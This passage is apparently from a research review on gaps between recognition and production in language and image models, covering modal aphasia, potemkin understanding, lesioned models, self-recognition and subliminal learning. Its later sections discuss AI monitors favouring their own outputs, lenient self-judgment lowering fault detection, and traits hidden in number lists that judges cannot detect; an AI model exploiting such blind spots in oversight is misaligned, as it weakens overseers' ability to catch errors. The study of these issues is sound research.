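They therefore ran controlled experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters and Harmon with 1.5 billion. They trained only the language model at the core of each, so whatever the models learned had to be stored there. The training data was 600 portraits of invented people with invented names, covering every combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. Given only a name, both models drew portraits with mostly the right features. On multiple-choice questions about the same features,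 they were about a third as accurate as in their drawings, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

In another experiment, Aerni and colleagues gave made-up words to shapes, positions, background colours and background patterns. They trained the models on 80% of the 840 possible combinations. The models could also draw the remaining combinations, so they had learned how to depict each word rather than just memorizing whole pictures. But they mostly failed to identify what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its images but scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked which position a word stood for. For shapes, it scored about 23%, compared with 14% expected from guessing.

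The poster test compares production in images with production in text. In the experiments with faces and made-up words, the models only had to choose an answer, so those experiments compare production in images with recognition in text. Recognition is usually easier than production, which makes scores near chance more striking.

Aerni and colleagues think the cause is similar to that of the reversal curse. A web page is more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster, so models get more training in going from the title to the picture than to words. The controlled experiments took this imbalance to an extreme by training models to draw the new faces but not to describe them. Knowledge learned through drawing evidently doesn't carry over to text by itself, but these experiments don't show how a model would do after learning the same faces in both forms.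 The gap matters for safety because a safeguard that covers only text can leave the same content available in images.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested whether training can close the gap. They taught three newer models 350 invented facts through pictures alone. For instance, a caption might name a player, Arvenbrock, whose jersey number appeared only in the picture. They then gave the models extra training on half of the facts, including examples of drawing a picture, reading the answer off it and stating the answer in words. The last two columns show how well the models stated the other half.

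| Model | Draws the fact | States it | States it after extra training | States it after extra training, drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 29% | 35% |

Guessing would score about 16%. Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from pictures to text, but before the extra training only SenseNova-U1 beat chance, and only by four points. The jersey numbers are better evidence because they are hard to guess. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of them correctly and stated none, and the extra training did not change that. When the models drew the jersey before answering, SenseNova-U1 stated 20% of the numbers in the held-out half and GLM-Omni stated 36%. For those numbers at least, the models had the information and could read it from their own drawings, but they couldn't state the number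 from the name alone.

Other researchers find the opposite gap, sometimes in the same model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. On questions about world knowledge, BAGEL was right 88% of the time in words and 59% in pictures. *UniCorn* (2026) likens this weakness to conduction aphasia, but the comparison is loose, because people with that condition speak fluently and mainly have trouble repeating what they hear. *GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes the weakness partly to the narrow connection between the language model and the image generator in many of these systems. A model may draw New York's Charging Bull when the prompt names it but fail when it has to identify the statue from a description.

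The direction of the gap seems to depend largely on how a model learned the fact. Li and colleagues taught their facts through pictures, but models probably learn who wrote a novel mostly from text. Wang and colleagues also trained models to swap one object for another, such as a microwave for a rice cooker. Training a model's text answers hardly changed its pictures, and vice versa. A name may therefore have separate links to words and to pictures, much like the two directions of a fact in the reversal curse.

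### Stating a rule without applying it

Models can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this after Potemkin villages, façades with no real houses behind them. They argue that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

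Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, *S*. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels each example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. If a person's interpretation agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone, it must agree everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if this inference fails:

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but} \quad f \neq f^*$$

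"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models that could define a concept could also use it, with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether a given example was valid, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

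Defining, writing and editing are all production, so only the judging task tests recognition. The models had a lower raw error rate in judging than in writing, but a higher one after the correction for guessing. The paper's opening example shows the more familiar pattern, in which recognition is better than production. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and failed to complete a poem in it, but then recognized that its own words did not rhyme.

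Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate query, to classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The rate was only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so language models are not inherently this inconsistent. A contradiction doesn't show whether the model made the mistake when writing or when classifying.

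A LessWrong post, *Let's Look at Another "LLMs Lack True Understanding" Paper*, objects that students often memorize a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. This objection is serious because the paper has no human baseline for the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues did test a longer keystone that also required several correct judgments of examples, but it predicted later success only slightly better. The post also criticizes the use of Reddit posts as examples of psychological biases, and the doubling of error rates to correct for guessing. The post is right that the doubled numbers are hard to read, but it halves all three failure rates, although according to the paper only the judging score was doubled.

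Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes a stronger claim about rules, arguing that models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out along separate pathways. When asked to compare 9.9 and 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and used the same two numbers as an example, this time with the right answer. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". The proposed divide between describing and doing differs from the one between recognition and production. Explaining a method is production, but carrying one out can be recognition, as in choosing the larger of two given numbers, or production, as in multiplication, Zhang's other main example.

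Zhang's main evidence for separate pathways comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older model. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction for solving the problem, an equation with its answer, and a sentence about an everyday situation with the same numbers. The model's representations of the instructions clustered far from those of the other two. But the instructions also differ in wording and style, so they would probably cluster separately even if the model used one mechanism for both explaining and calculating. To show that the pathways are separate, Zhang would have to change one pathway and find that the other still worked.

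Zhang also argues that no choice of weights would let a transformer multiply exactly in a single pass, but this rests on the mistaken claim that whole-number multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. In the Claude example, the model got the comparison right when it wrote out the steps, which shows that explanation and execution can work together. Zhang sets aside tools and explicit reasoning as workarounds, so the argument applies at most to models that answer immediately.

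### Why checking is easier in some studies and harder in others

These results seem to conflict with the finding that models can verify facts before they can state them. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers compared different things.

Davidson and colleagues compared a model's verification with its own production, while West and colleagues compared models with people, so both can be right about the same model. A model may be better at checking than at producing and still be further behind people at checking than at producing, as the image results in *The Generative AI Paradox* suggest.

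Production is also easier when many answers are acceptable. A question about a date has one right answer, whereas a request for a story or a summary has many. In *GuessBench* (2025), which uses the building game Minecraft, Gemini 2.0 Flash made an acceptable build 80% of the time but identified only 40% of the builds it was shown. A build was acceptable if it contained the requested things and looked plausible, so the model could use any design that worked. To identify a build, it had to find the right answer for a design that someone else had chosen. If production had to match one particular design, it might well become the harder task.

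Finally, judging or explaining content may require a different skill from producing it. A model can confirm the capital of France using much the same association that it would use to name it. But judging whether a definition is complete requires noticing what the text leaves out, and explaining a simulation requires separating causes from everything else that happened. A model can lack these skills and still write good definitions or simulate the steps correctly. In modal aphasia, the model has to give the same information in a different medium rather than check it.

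One earlier result is an exception to the rule that recognition is easier than production. After description-first training, LLaMA3-8B produced names that it could barely pick from a list, even though the test compared the model with itself and each question had one right answer. The direction of training explains this result better than any of these differences.

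## Do reading and writing depend on different parts of a model?

The number of competing answers, the direction of training and the design of the test can explain most gaps between recognition and production, even if the same parts of a model do both. Models might still use separate parts for each, and researchers have looked for them by studying models' behaviour, examining activations at different points in a text, and damaging models much as strokes damage brains. They contrast production with "interpretation", "perception" or "processing", all of which roughly mean reading.

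### The same words, read and written

Psychologists can test people's writing and reading with almost the same task. After "John infuriated Bill.", a person continuing the story has to choose whom to mention next. After "John infuriated Bill. He", they first have to work out who "he" is. The verb affects both choices, because "infuriated" suggests that John caused the event, while "praised" suggests that Bill did. But people choose the subject, John, more often when the pronoun is already there. In the human data that *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used for comparison, the difference was 17 percentage points after verbs like "infuriated" and 35 after verbs like "praised".

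One set of expectations is enough to produce this difference. Writers use pronouns more often for subjects, so the pronoun is itself a clue, and Bayes' rule combines it with the expectation of who comes next:

$$P(\text{John} \mid \text{he}) = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{John})\,P(\text{John})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{John})\,P(\text{John}) + P(\text{he} \mid \text{Bill})\,P(\text{Bill})}$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that writers mention John next 40% of the time and Bill 60%, and that they use "he" for 80% of mentions of John but 40% of mentions of Bill. A reader who sees "he" should then expect John with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 57%. The reader favours John even though the writer, who knows the same things, favours Bill.

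Lam and colleagues gave 541 items of each kind to two Llama models, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, using four types of prompt. Only six of the 16 combinations of model and prompt showed a difference in the same direction as in people. When the prompt asked for a yes or no, the difference for Llama-3.3 70B was close to the human size, with 21 and 31 points. Even then, the verb had much less effect on the model than on people. In the writing task, the two kinds of verb differed by 19 points for the model and 47 for people.

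The yes/no prompt also changes what the experiment measures. It asks whether the next sentence will begin with the subject, so the model makes a judgment in both tasks and never writes the sentence. When the models continued the story, as people had, the results were the least human-like. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models respond to different questions than about reading and writing.

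Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured probabilities instead of verdicts. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, all animals or pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. Then they fed the same tokens back to the model after a different prompt, which either reworded the request for a poem or asked the model to rate one. Across four writing prompts and three rating prompts, switching from writing to rating changed a token's probability by 0.035 on average, about 1.8 times as much as switching between two writing prompts. Four other models showed the same pattern.

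The effect was strongest at the start of the poem. For the first pair of prompts they tried, the average change at token *x* roughly followed

$$D(x) = 0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$$

which falls from 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. The corresponding curve for two writing prompts is at about 0.008 by then. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the two curves level off without meeting.

This control may be too weak. Two prompts for a poem set the same task, while a prompt for a rating sets a different one, so any model that uses its prompt should predict different text for the rating. A fairer control would be a different writing task, such as continuing or translating a poem. In both conditions, Marklová and colleagues also measure the model's predictions of the next text, which don't show what it has understood of the poem.

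### Where an instruction takes effect

A prompt usually contains an instruction and some text to apply it to. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the instruction changes how a model reads the text or only what it does afterwards. They used five yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario is plausible. They put the instruction before the text, put it after, or replaced it with four worked examples. For each arrangement, they trained probes to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, separately at the text tokens and at the answer tokens.

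The arrangement hardly affected the activations at the text, where the probes' accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way. At the answer, the probes' accuracy varied by up to 2.2 points. The probes at the answer also tracked the models' actual accuracy much better. Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.62 for the answer and −0.15 for the text.

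Waldis and colleagues then blocked parts of attention, the mechanism through which each token takes in information from earlier ones. Accuracy fell by 4 points when they blocked attention from the text to the instruction, and by 58 points when they blocked it from everything after the instruction. In the second case, the probes at the answer lost only 3 points.

The 58-point drop took accuracy with the instruction first from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% that a model would score by guessing "yes" or "no" at random. The models must mostly have stopped answering "yes" or "no", which makes sense because the request for those words was in the instruction. The correct verdict was still nearly as easy to read from the activations, so the models had kept their judgment but lost the instruction for what to do with it.

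This is good evidence that instructions act mainly when the model produces its answer, at least in short yes/no tasks. But the same weights process the text and the answer, so the evidence doesn't show that the model has separate parts for reading and writing. Waldis and colleagues call the distinction an analytical lens. What they call "production" is a one-word verdict on supplied text, which would usually count as a test of recognition.

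Larger models seem to improve at both stages, but more at the answer. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the information that probes found grew by 46% at the answer and 30% at the text. For OLMo 2, it grew by 30% and 20%.

### Do damaged models resemble people with aphasia?

Lesions are a more direct way to look for separate parts. Many people with aphasia after a stroke have trouble naming pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared 88 patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, on the same 175 pictures. They added random noise to the model's weights, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million answers. A classifier sorted the answers into the eight categories that clinicians use. For each category, the researchers compared which pictures produced it in the patients and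 in the model. The last column gives Spearman's ρ, another measure of correlation between rankings.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Example | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "chair" | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds similar | "gat" | 0.35 |
| Word related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Word related in sound only | "mat" | 0.11 |
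| Nonword that sounds unrelated | "blick" | 0.08 |

Correct answers and five types of error aligned, but the last two types did not. Yang and colleagues had predicted both failures, because LLaVA works with written tokens and has no representation of speech sounds. They take the results as evidence that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages.

The similar-sounding nonwords complicate this argument because they are also errors of sound, yet they aligned. Yang and colleagues suggest that some pictures are hard for both the model and the patients, so both produce nonwords, but for different reasons. This is plausible, but shared difficulty might then also explain much of the other alignment. Once the researchers excluded failures to respond, the model's most common error on a picture never matched the patients'.

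An earlier study, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), reported that lesions can reproduce an individual patient's mix of errors, although words related to the correct one only in sound were again too rare. Neither result is of much use for understanding reading, because naming a picture is production, and a model that fails may not even have seen the picture correctly. LLaVA misidentified some objects that patients named easily, such as a ball and a rake.

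The resemblance is much weaker when models write longer text. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about a billion parameters each and set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero at a time. They scored 112,426 answers with the Text Aphasia Battery, a set of prompts and a checklist of symptoms that can appear in writing. They applied the same checklist to 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcripts from people with aphasia and healthy speakers.

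All the symptoms appeared in the models, but at very different rates than in people. The meaning was unclear in 45% of human responses and 14% of model responses. Signs of trouble finding words appeared in 22% of human responses and 0.3% of model responses. Models got stuck in repetition more often, in 43% of responses compared with 11% for people. In people, symptoms also tend to occur together. In a smaller set labelled by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

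Some of this difference comes from the method, since greedy decoding encourages repetition, as Roll and colleagues acknowledge. They also damaged one component at a time, whereas a stroke can destroy a large area.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict them. Its researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and looked for lesions that made the answer sound aphasic. They trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts to recognize healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and milder aphasias, along with the garbled text typical of broken models. The lesions removed attention heads, the small units that carry out attention within each layer. The search had three steps:

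1. Remove each head on its own and rank the heads by how much the answer then resembles the target.
2. Remove heads together, in that order, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%.
3. Put back every head that the lesion turns out not to need.

The search reached the target in 38 of 42 settings, which combined seven older models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). With four newer Qwen3.5 models included, it reached the target in 54 of 66. An earlier method that matched the wording of patients' transcripts had reached the target in only two settings.

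The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Roll and colleagues surveyed what lesions usually do, while the other study searched many combinations of heads for one answer that a classifier would accept. On other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers from the Broca and Wernicke lesions it found matched the lesion's type. One answer that counted as Broca-like, "You have to ask for it!", is a grammatical sentence. So lesions can make a model produce an answer that looks like a type of aphasia, but they don't seem to give it a stable syndrome.

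### What the lesions did to comprehension

One of these lesions removed 101 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat. The model still answered "yes" when asked whether it knew the story of Cinderella, but its version of the story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The "yes" is not independent evidence that the lesion spared understanding, because the search rejected any lesion that made the model deny knowing the story. The same lesion also cut the model's score on 15 short questions from 8 to 2.

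Those questions come from the Text Aphasia Battery. Five ask the model to choose one of six words, such as the one that names an animal with a mane, five are yes/no questions, and five ask it to repeat something exactly. Across the 54 successful lesions, the median score was 4, compared with 8.5 for the intact models, and 41 of the lesions lowered the model's score by at least two items. A model that guessed on the word-choice and yes/no questions and failed every repetition would average 3.3, only slightly below the median for lesioned models.

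The Qwen3.5 models had the most room for their scores to fall, because they got 13 or 14 items right when intact. With five items of each kind, their scores fell by an average of 2.1 for picking words, 2.8 for yes/no questions and 4.0 for repetition.

These items don't measure comprehension very well. The model has to write its answer, so a problem with writing can look like a problem with understanding. The correct word is also always first in the list, so a model that copied the list would get full marks.

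A multiple-choice test on world history avoids the first problem because the model didn't have to write anything. The researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. The intact Llama-2 models scored 68% and 72%. After each lesion to these models, accuracy was between 20% and 27%, about what guessing would give. The lesions evidently damaged more than writing, though this test can't distinguish damage to reading the question from damage to knowing the history or matching an answer to its letter.

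In the published scores, models with Broca lesions tended to do worse on comprehension than models with Wernicke lesions, the opposite of the pattern in human aphasia. The median score on the 15 short items was 2 with Broca lesions and 4 with Wernicke lesions. In 13 cases the search found both types for the same model and task, and the model with the Wernicke lesion did better in nine of them and worse in two. The Broca lesions were somewhat larger, with a median of 81 heads against 63, so their lower scores may only reflect more severe damage. The two types also shared about half the heads of the smaller lesion, three times as many as expected by chance.

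The researchers then tested when the missing heads mattered. They restored the heads' normal outputs while the model read the prompt, so that the heads were missing only while it wrote. The target speech pattern disappeared for 53 of the 54 lesions, and the median score on the short items rose from 4 to 8. Most of the apparent writing disorder therefore began while the model read the prompt. A model keeps using the prompt's activations as it writes, so an error in them can affect every later word.

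The heads probably still do something during writing, because the restored answers weren't always normal. Among lesions to models that had sounded healthy when intact, restoring the heads undid 40, but only 22 of the resulting answers sounded healthy, and 13 were garbled.

Steering gives some further evidence that reading and writing overlap. The researchers had models read transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, then subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. Adding the difference to an intact model's activations made its writing sound aphasic, and unlike the lesions, this often worked on new prompts. When the researchers steered towards Broca's aphasia, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers as Broca-like, and at least one labelled 9 as Wernicke-like. When they steered towards Wernicke's aphasia, the counts were 13 of 77 for Broca-like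 and 44 for Wernicke-like.

A pattern that the researchers extracted from text they supplied also controls the text a model writes. This would be surprising if reading and writing used unrelated representations. The evidence would be stronger if the transcripts had been messages from someone else instead of prefills.

### Circuits for different abilities

Interpretability researchers also look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's connections that can perform a task with the rest disabled. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for five formal tasks, which involve grammar and word meaning, with circuits for five functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Across five models, formal and functional circuits shared few connections, but formal circuits also shared few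 with each other. The division was clearer when the researchers tested each circuit on the other tasks, because circuits did better on tasks from their own group.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a sharper separation between language and arithmetic. The circuit for solving "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the one for solving "two times one plus three", but different from the one for only spelling out the expression in words. The circuits seem to depend more on the task than on the form of the text. In both studies, every task requires a model to read a prompt and predict what comes next, so each circuit runs from input to output. A separation between two of these circuits is therefore not evidence about whether reading and writing are separate.

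### Is there a double dissociation?

None of these studies demonstrates a double dissociation between reading and writing. The closest case is the aphasia study's results for Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 1,024 heads. A search targeting Broca's aphasia found a lesion of 42 heads, and a search targeting any aphasia found another of 23 heads. The table shows how the model did on the Text Aphasia Battery, which neither search had used. Another language model judged the five longer texts.

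| Llama-2-7B-chat | Short items correct, of 15 | Symptoms per longer text, of 19 | Longer texts impaired, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 42 heads removed | 7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 23 heads removed | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The larger lesion ruined the longer texts but did not affect the short answers, while the smaller one had roughly the opposite effect. Each lesioned model also outperformed the other on one of the tests, the comparison Shallice recommends.

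But among 54 lesions, one lopsided pair could easily arise by chance. On the history test, both lesions reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, so the larger one didn't spare reading in general. The smaller one didn't spare writing in general either, since the search selected it for making the Cinderella story sound aphasic. Showing that the contrast is real would take many more items and repeated lesions around the same heads.

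The evidence for a single dissociation is better. Roll and colleagues found that their lesioned models still gave higher probabilities to the words of healthy speakers than to those of people with aphasia. This preference was just as strong whichever lesion they made, even when it badly disrupted the models' writing. But aphasic speech is often very different from healthy speech, so a model could probably tell them apart even with little of its ability left.

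One half of a double dissociation between reading and writing is probably easier to find than the other. Damage to the output vectors could stop a model from writing certain words while it still reads them normally. Impairing reading without impairing writing is harder, because a model processes each token it has written before it chooses the next one. A lesion that removed all reading would leave it unable to continue its own sentence. The most plausible candidate is a narrower lesion that stops a model from using the prompt but lets it keep track of its own text, so that it might write fluent text that doesn't fit the prompt.

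## Can a model recognize its own output well enough to monitor it?

A model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next one, but a copy of the model that later reads the finished text may not recognize it as its own. This matters because developers often have one copy of a model check another's work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) mentions benchmarks, reward models and self-refinement as examples. A copy that recognizes the text as its own might judge it too leniently. But a monitor can find a mistake without identifying its source, so the ability to recognize authorship and the ability to recognize faults need separate evidence.

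### Conflicting results on authorship

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time, so the summaries contain enough clues to identify their author.

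When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and even GPT-4 rarely identified a summary as its own. In signal-detection terms, it had some ability to distinguish its own text from other text but a very high threshold for answering "yes".

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them recognize themselves. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, then each had to pick out its own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would have been right half the time, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell them apart but tended to pick the better one.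 The models chose in much the same way when asked which answer they preferred.

This habit could also explain part of GPT-4's success with summaries, because GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models. The two weaker models had trouble telling their own summaries from those of stronger models.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model judged all of them. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the long texts, they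 named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with those two families, though in one case GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name.

The naming results are strong evidence that the models couldn't identify authors in this test. The yes/no results are weaker evidence, because a model can have real ability and still score below 90% accuracy. For example, a model that claims 80% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's has a *d*′ of about 1.7 but an accuracy of only 80%. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. Every model had an F1 score below 30%. A model that claimed 80% of its own texts would score that low only if it also claimed more than 39% of the others. For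 models that almost never said "yes", such as GPT-5, neither accuracy nor F1 is a good measure of what they could tell apart. GPT-5 wrote in one case that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which is a reason to set a high threshold for saying "yes".

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports much better results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older model. When shown one-sentence news summaries, the model gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own, and close to zero for those written by people. But it also said it had written summaries that came from the base model, which has different weights, and it gave a probability of only 5% for summaries it had written in the role of a pirate. The model seems to recognize text that its usual assistant character could have written, whether or not the model actually wrote it. There were only about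 30 summaries of each kind, but the differences are large.

The studies conflict partly because they compared models' own text with different alternatives. Models can fairly easily tell their own text from a person's, but Bai and colleagues included no human text. The reported failures may also be out of date, judging by the title of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

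### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model may also respond differently to its own text without saying that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. If *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

and the unit is the nat. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. It is zero when the model is certain.

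G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model writing unusually predictable text can't explain this, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

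Post-training seems to create the effect. The researchers compared successive versions of OLMo-3 32B, each reading its own text and text by other models. The base model's entropy was about the same on both. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text outside that turn.

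This is recognition only in a weak sense. The model's predictions depend on whether it wrote the text, so the difference shows up in its behaviour, not just in a probe. But the model may be more certain only because the text is going as it expected. G. and Lindsey found activations that track how surprising the latest token was, and steering them towards less surprise lowered entropy. A model could therefore respond this way to familiar text without representing who wrote it.

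When a model judges whether it wrote a text, it must use more than entropy. G. found that Llama reads famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence with very low entropy but correctly denies writing them. G. and Lindsey also found that models use a separate mechanism to report that someone has prefilled their answer. Researchers may be able to use low entropy as a sign of authorship, but a model acting as a monitor doesn't necessarily use it.

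*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that models have an implicit awareness of their own text that doesn't reach the output. Its three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, averaged only 39% to 49% accuracy when asked whether they had written a text. The researchers then built a classifier from the models' final-layer activations and used its predictions to steer the models towards the right answer, which raised accuracy to between 66% and 88%. But they built the classifier from texts whose source they already knew, so the improvement shows how well the classifier could identify the models' text. One model's activations also separated human text from ChatGPT's, so the activations may represent general differences in style rather than which text is the model's own.

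### Do models favour their own work?

Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which of two summaries was better. For every pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. At least one model in each pair must therefore be biased, because if one model's summaries are better in, say, 60% of comparisons, the other's can be better in only 40%.

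The researchers suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. When they fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This correlation suggests that recognition causes the preference, but the model chooses between the same two summaries in both tests, so anything that makes one summary stand out could affect both results. In a more direct test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

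Models may also favour their own text because it is familiar. G. and Lindsey cite 2024 work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges favour text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. The entropy results make this explanation more plausible, because a model tends to be less uncertain about what comes next in its own text. Bai and colleagues also doubt that self-recognition is the main cause, since the models they tested showed so little of it. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name won't make a judge neutral.

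A preference between two adequate summaries also doesn't show that a model will overlook its own mistakes. To test for leniency, researchers would need to show a monitor the same faulty work twice, once as its own and once as someone else's, and do the same with sound work. They need the sound work to distinguish leniency from poor detection, which requires a different remedy. Suppose a monitor gives faulty work suspicion scores that average two standard deviations above those for sound work, a *d*′ of 2. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, it catches 84% of faults and wrongly flags 16% of sound work. If it raises the threshold by one standard deviation for its own work, it catches only 50% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound work. Lowering the threshold would fix this completely, but it wouldn't help a monitor that scores faulty and sound work the same.

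### Finding an error and correcting it

In 2023, Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could correct them. They gave models step-by-step solutions to problems such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked them to find the first wrong step. The best model, GPT-4, found it only about half the time. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was, it could often correct it.

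Finding the first wrong step is harder than judging a single step, because the checker must also accept every step before it. A checker that judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Correcting a mistake is easier once someone has pointed out where it is. If a step has only two possible results, knowing that it is wrong is enough to know the right one. A monitor doesn't get this help, because it has to find the mistake itself.

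Newer models are better at checking themselves in some ways. Reasoning models, for example, rarely contradicted themselves when classifying their own examples of a concept. But a model can still correct an error without reporting it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it accepted an incomplete definition after filling in what was missing. A monitor that does this has missed the error, though the same behavior might be harmless in an assistant that rewrites the text.

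### Traits hidden in random numbers

Some features of a model's output are invisible even to a careful reader. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
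2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student now tends to choose owls more often. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using wolves as the favourite animal. With the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

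In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) describe how Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the teacher's trait in its lists of numbers. They asked language models to judge the lists and also tried in-context learning, in which a model sees examples in its prompt but its weights don't change. Neither method revealed the trait, although a model could acquire it by training on the lists.

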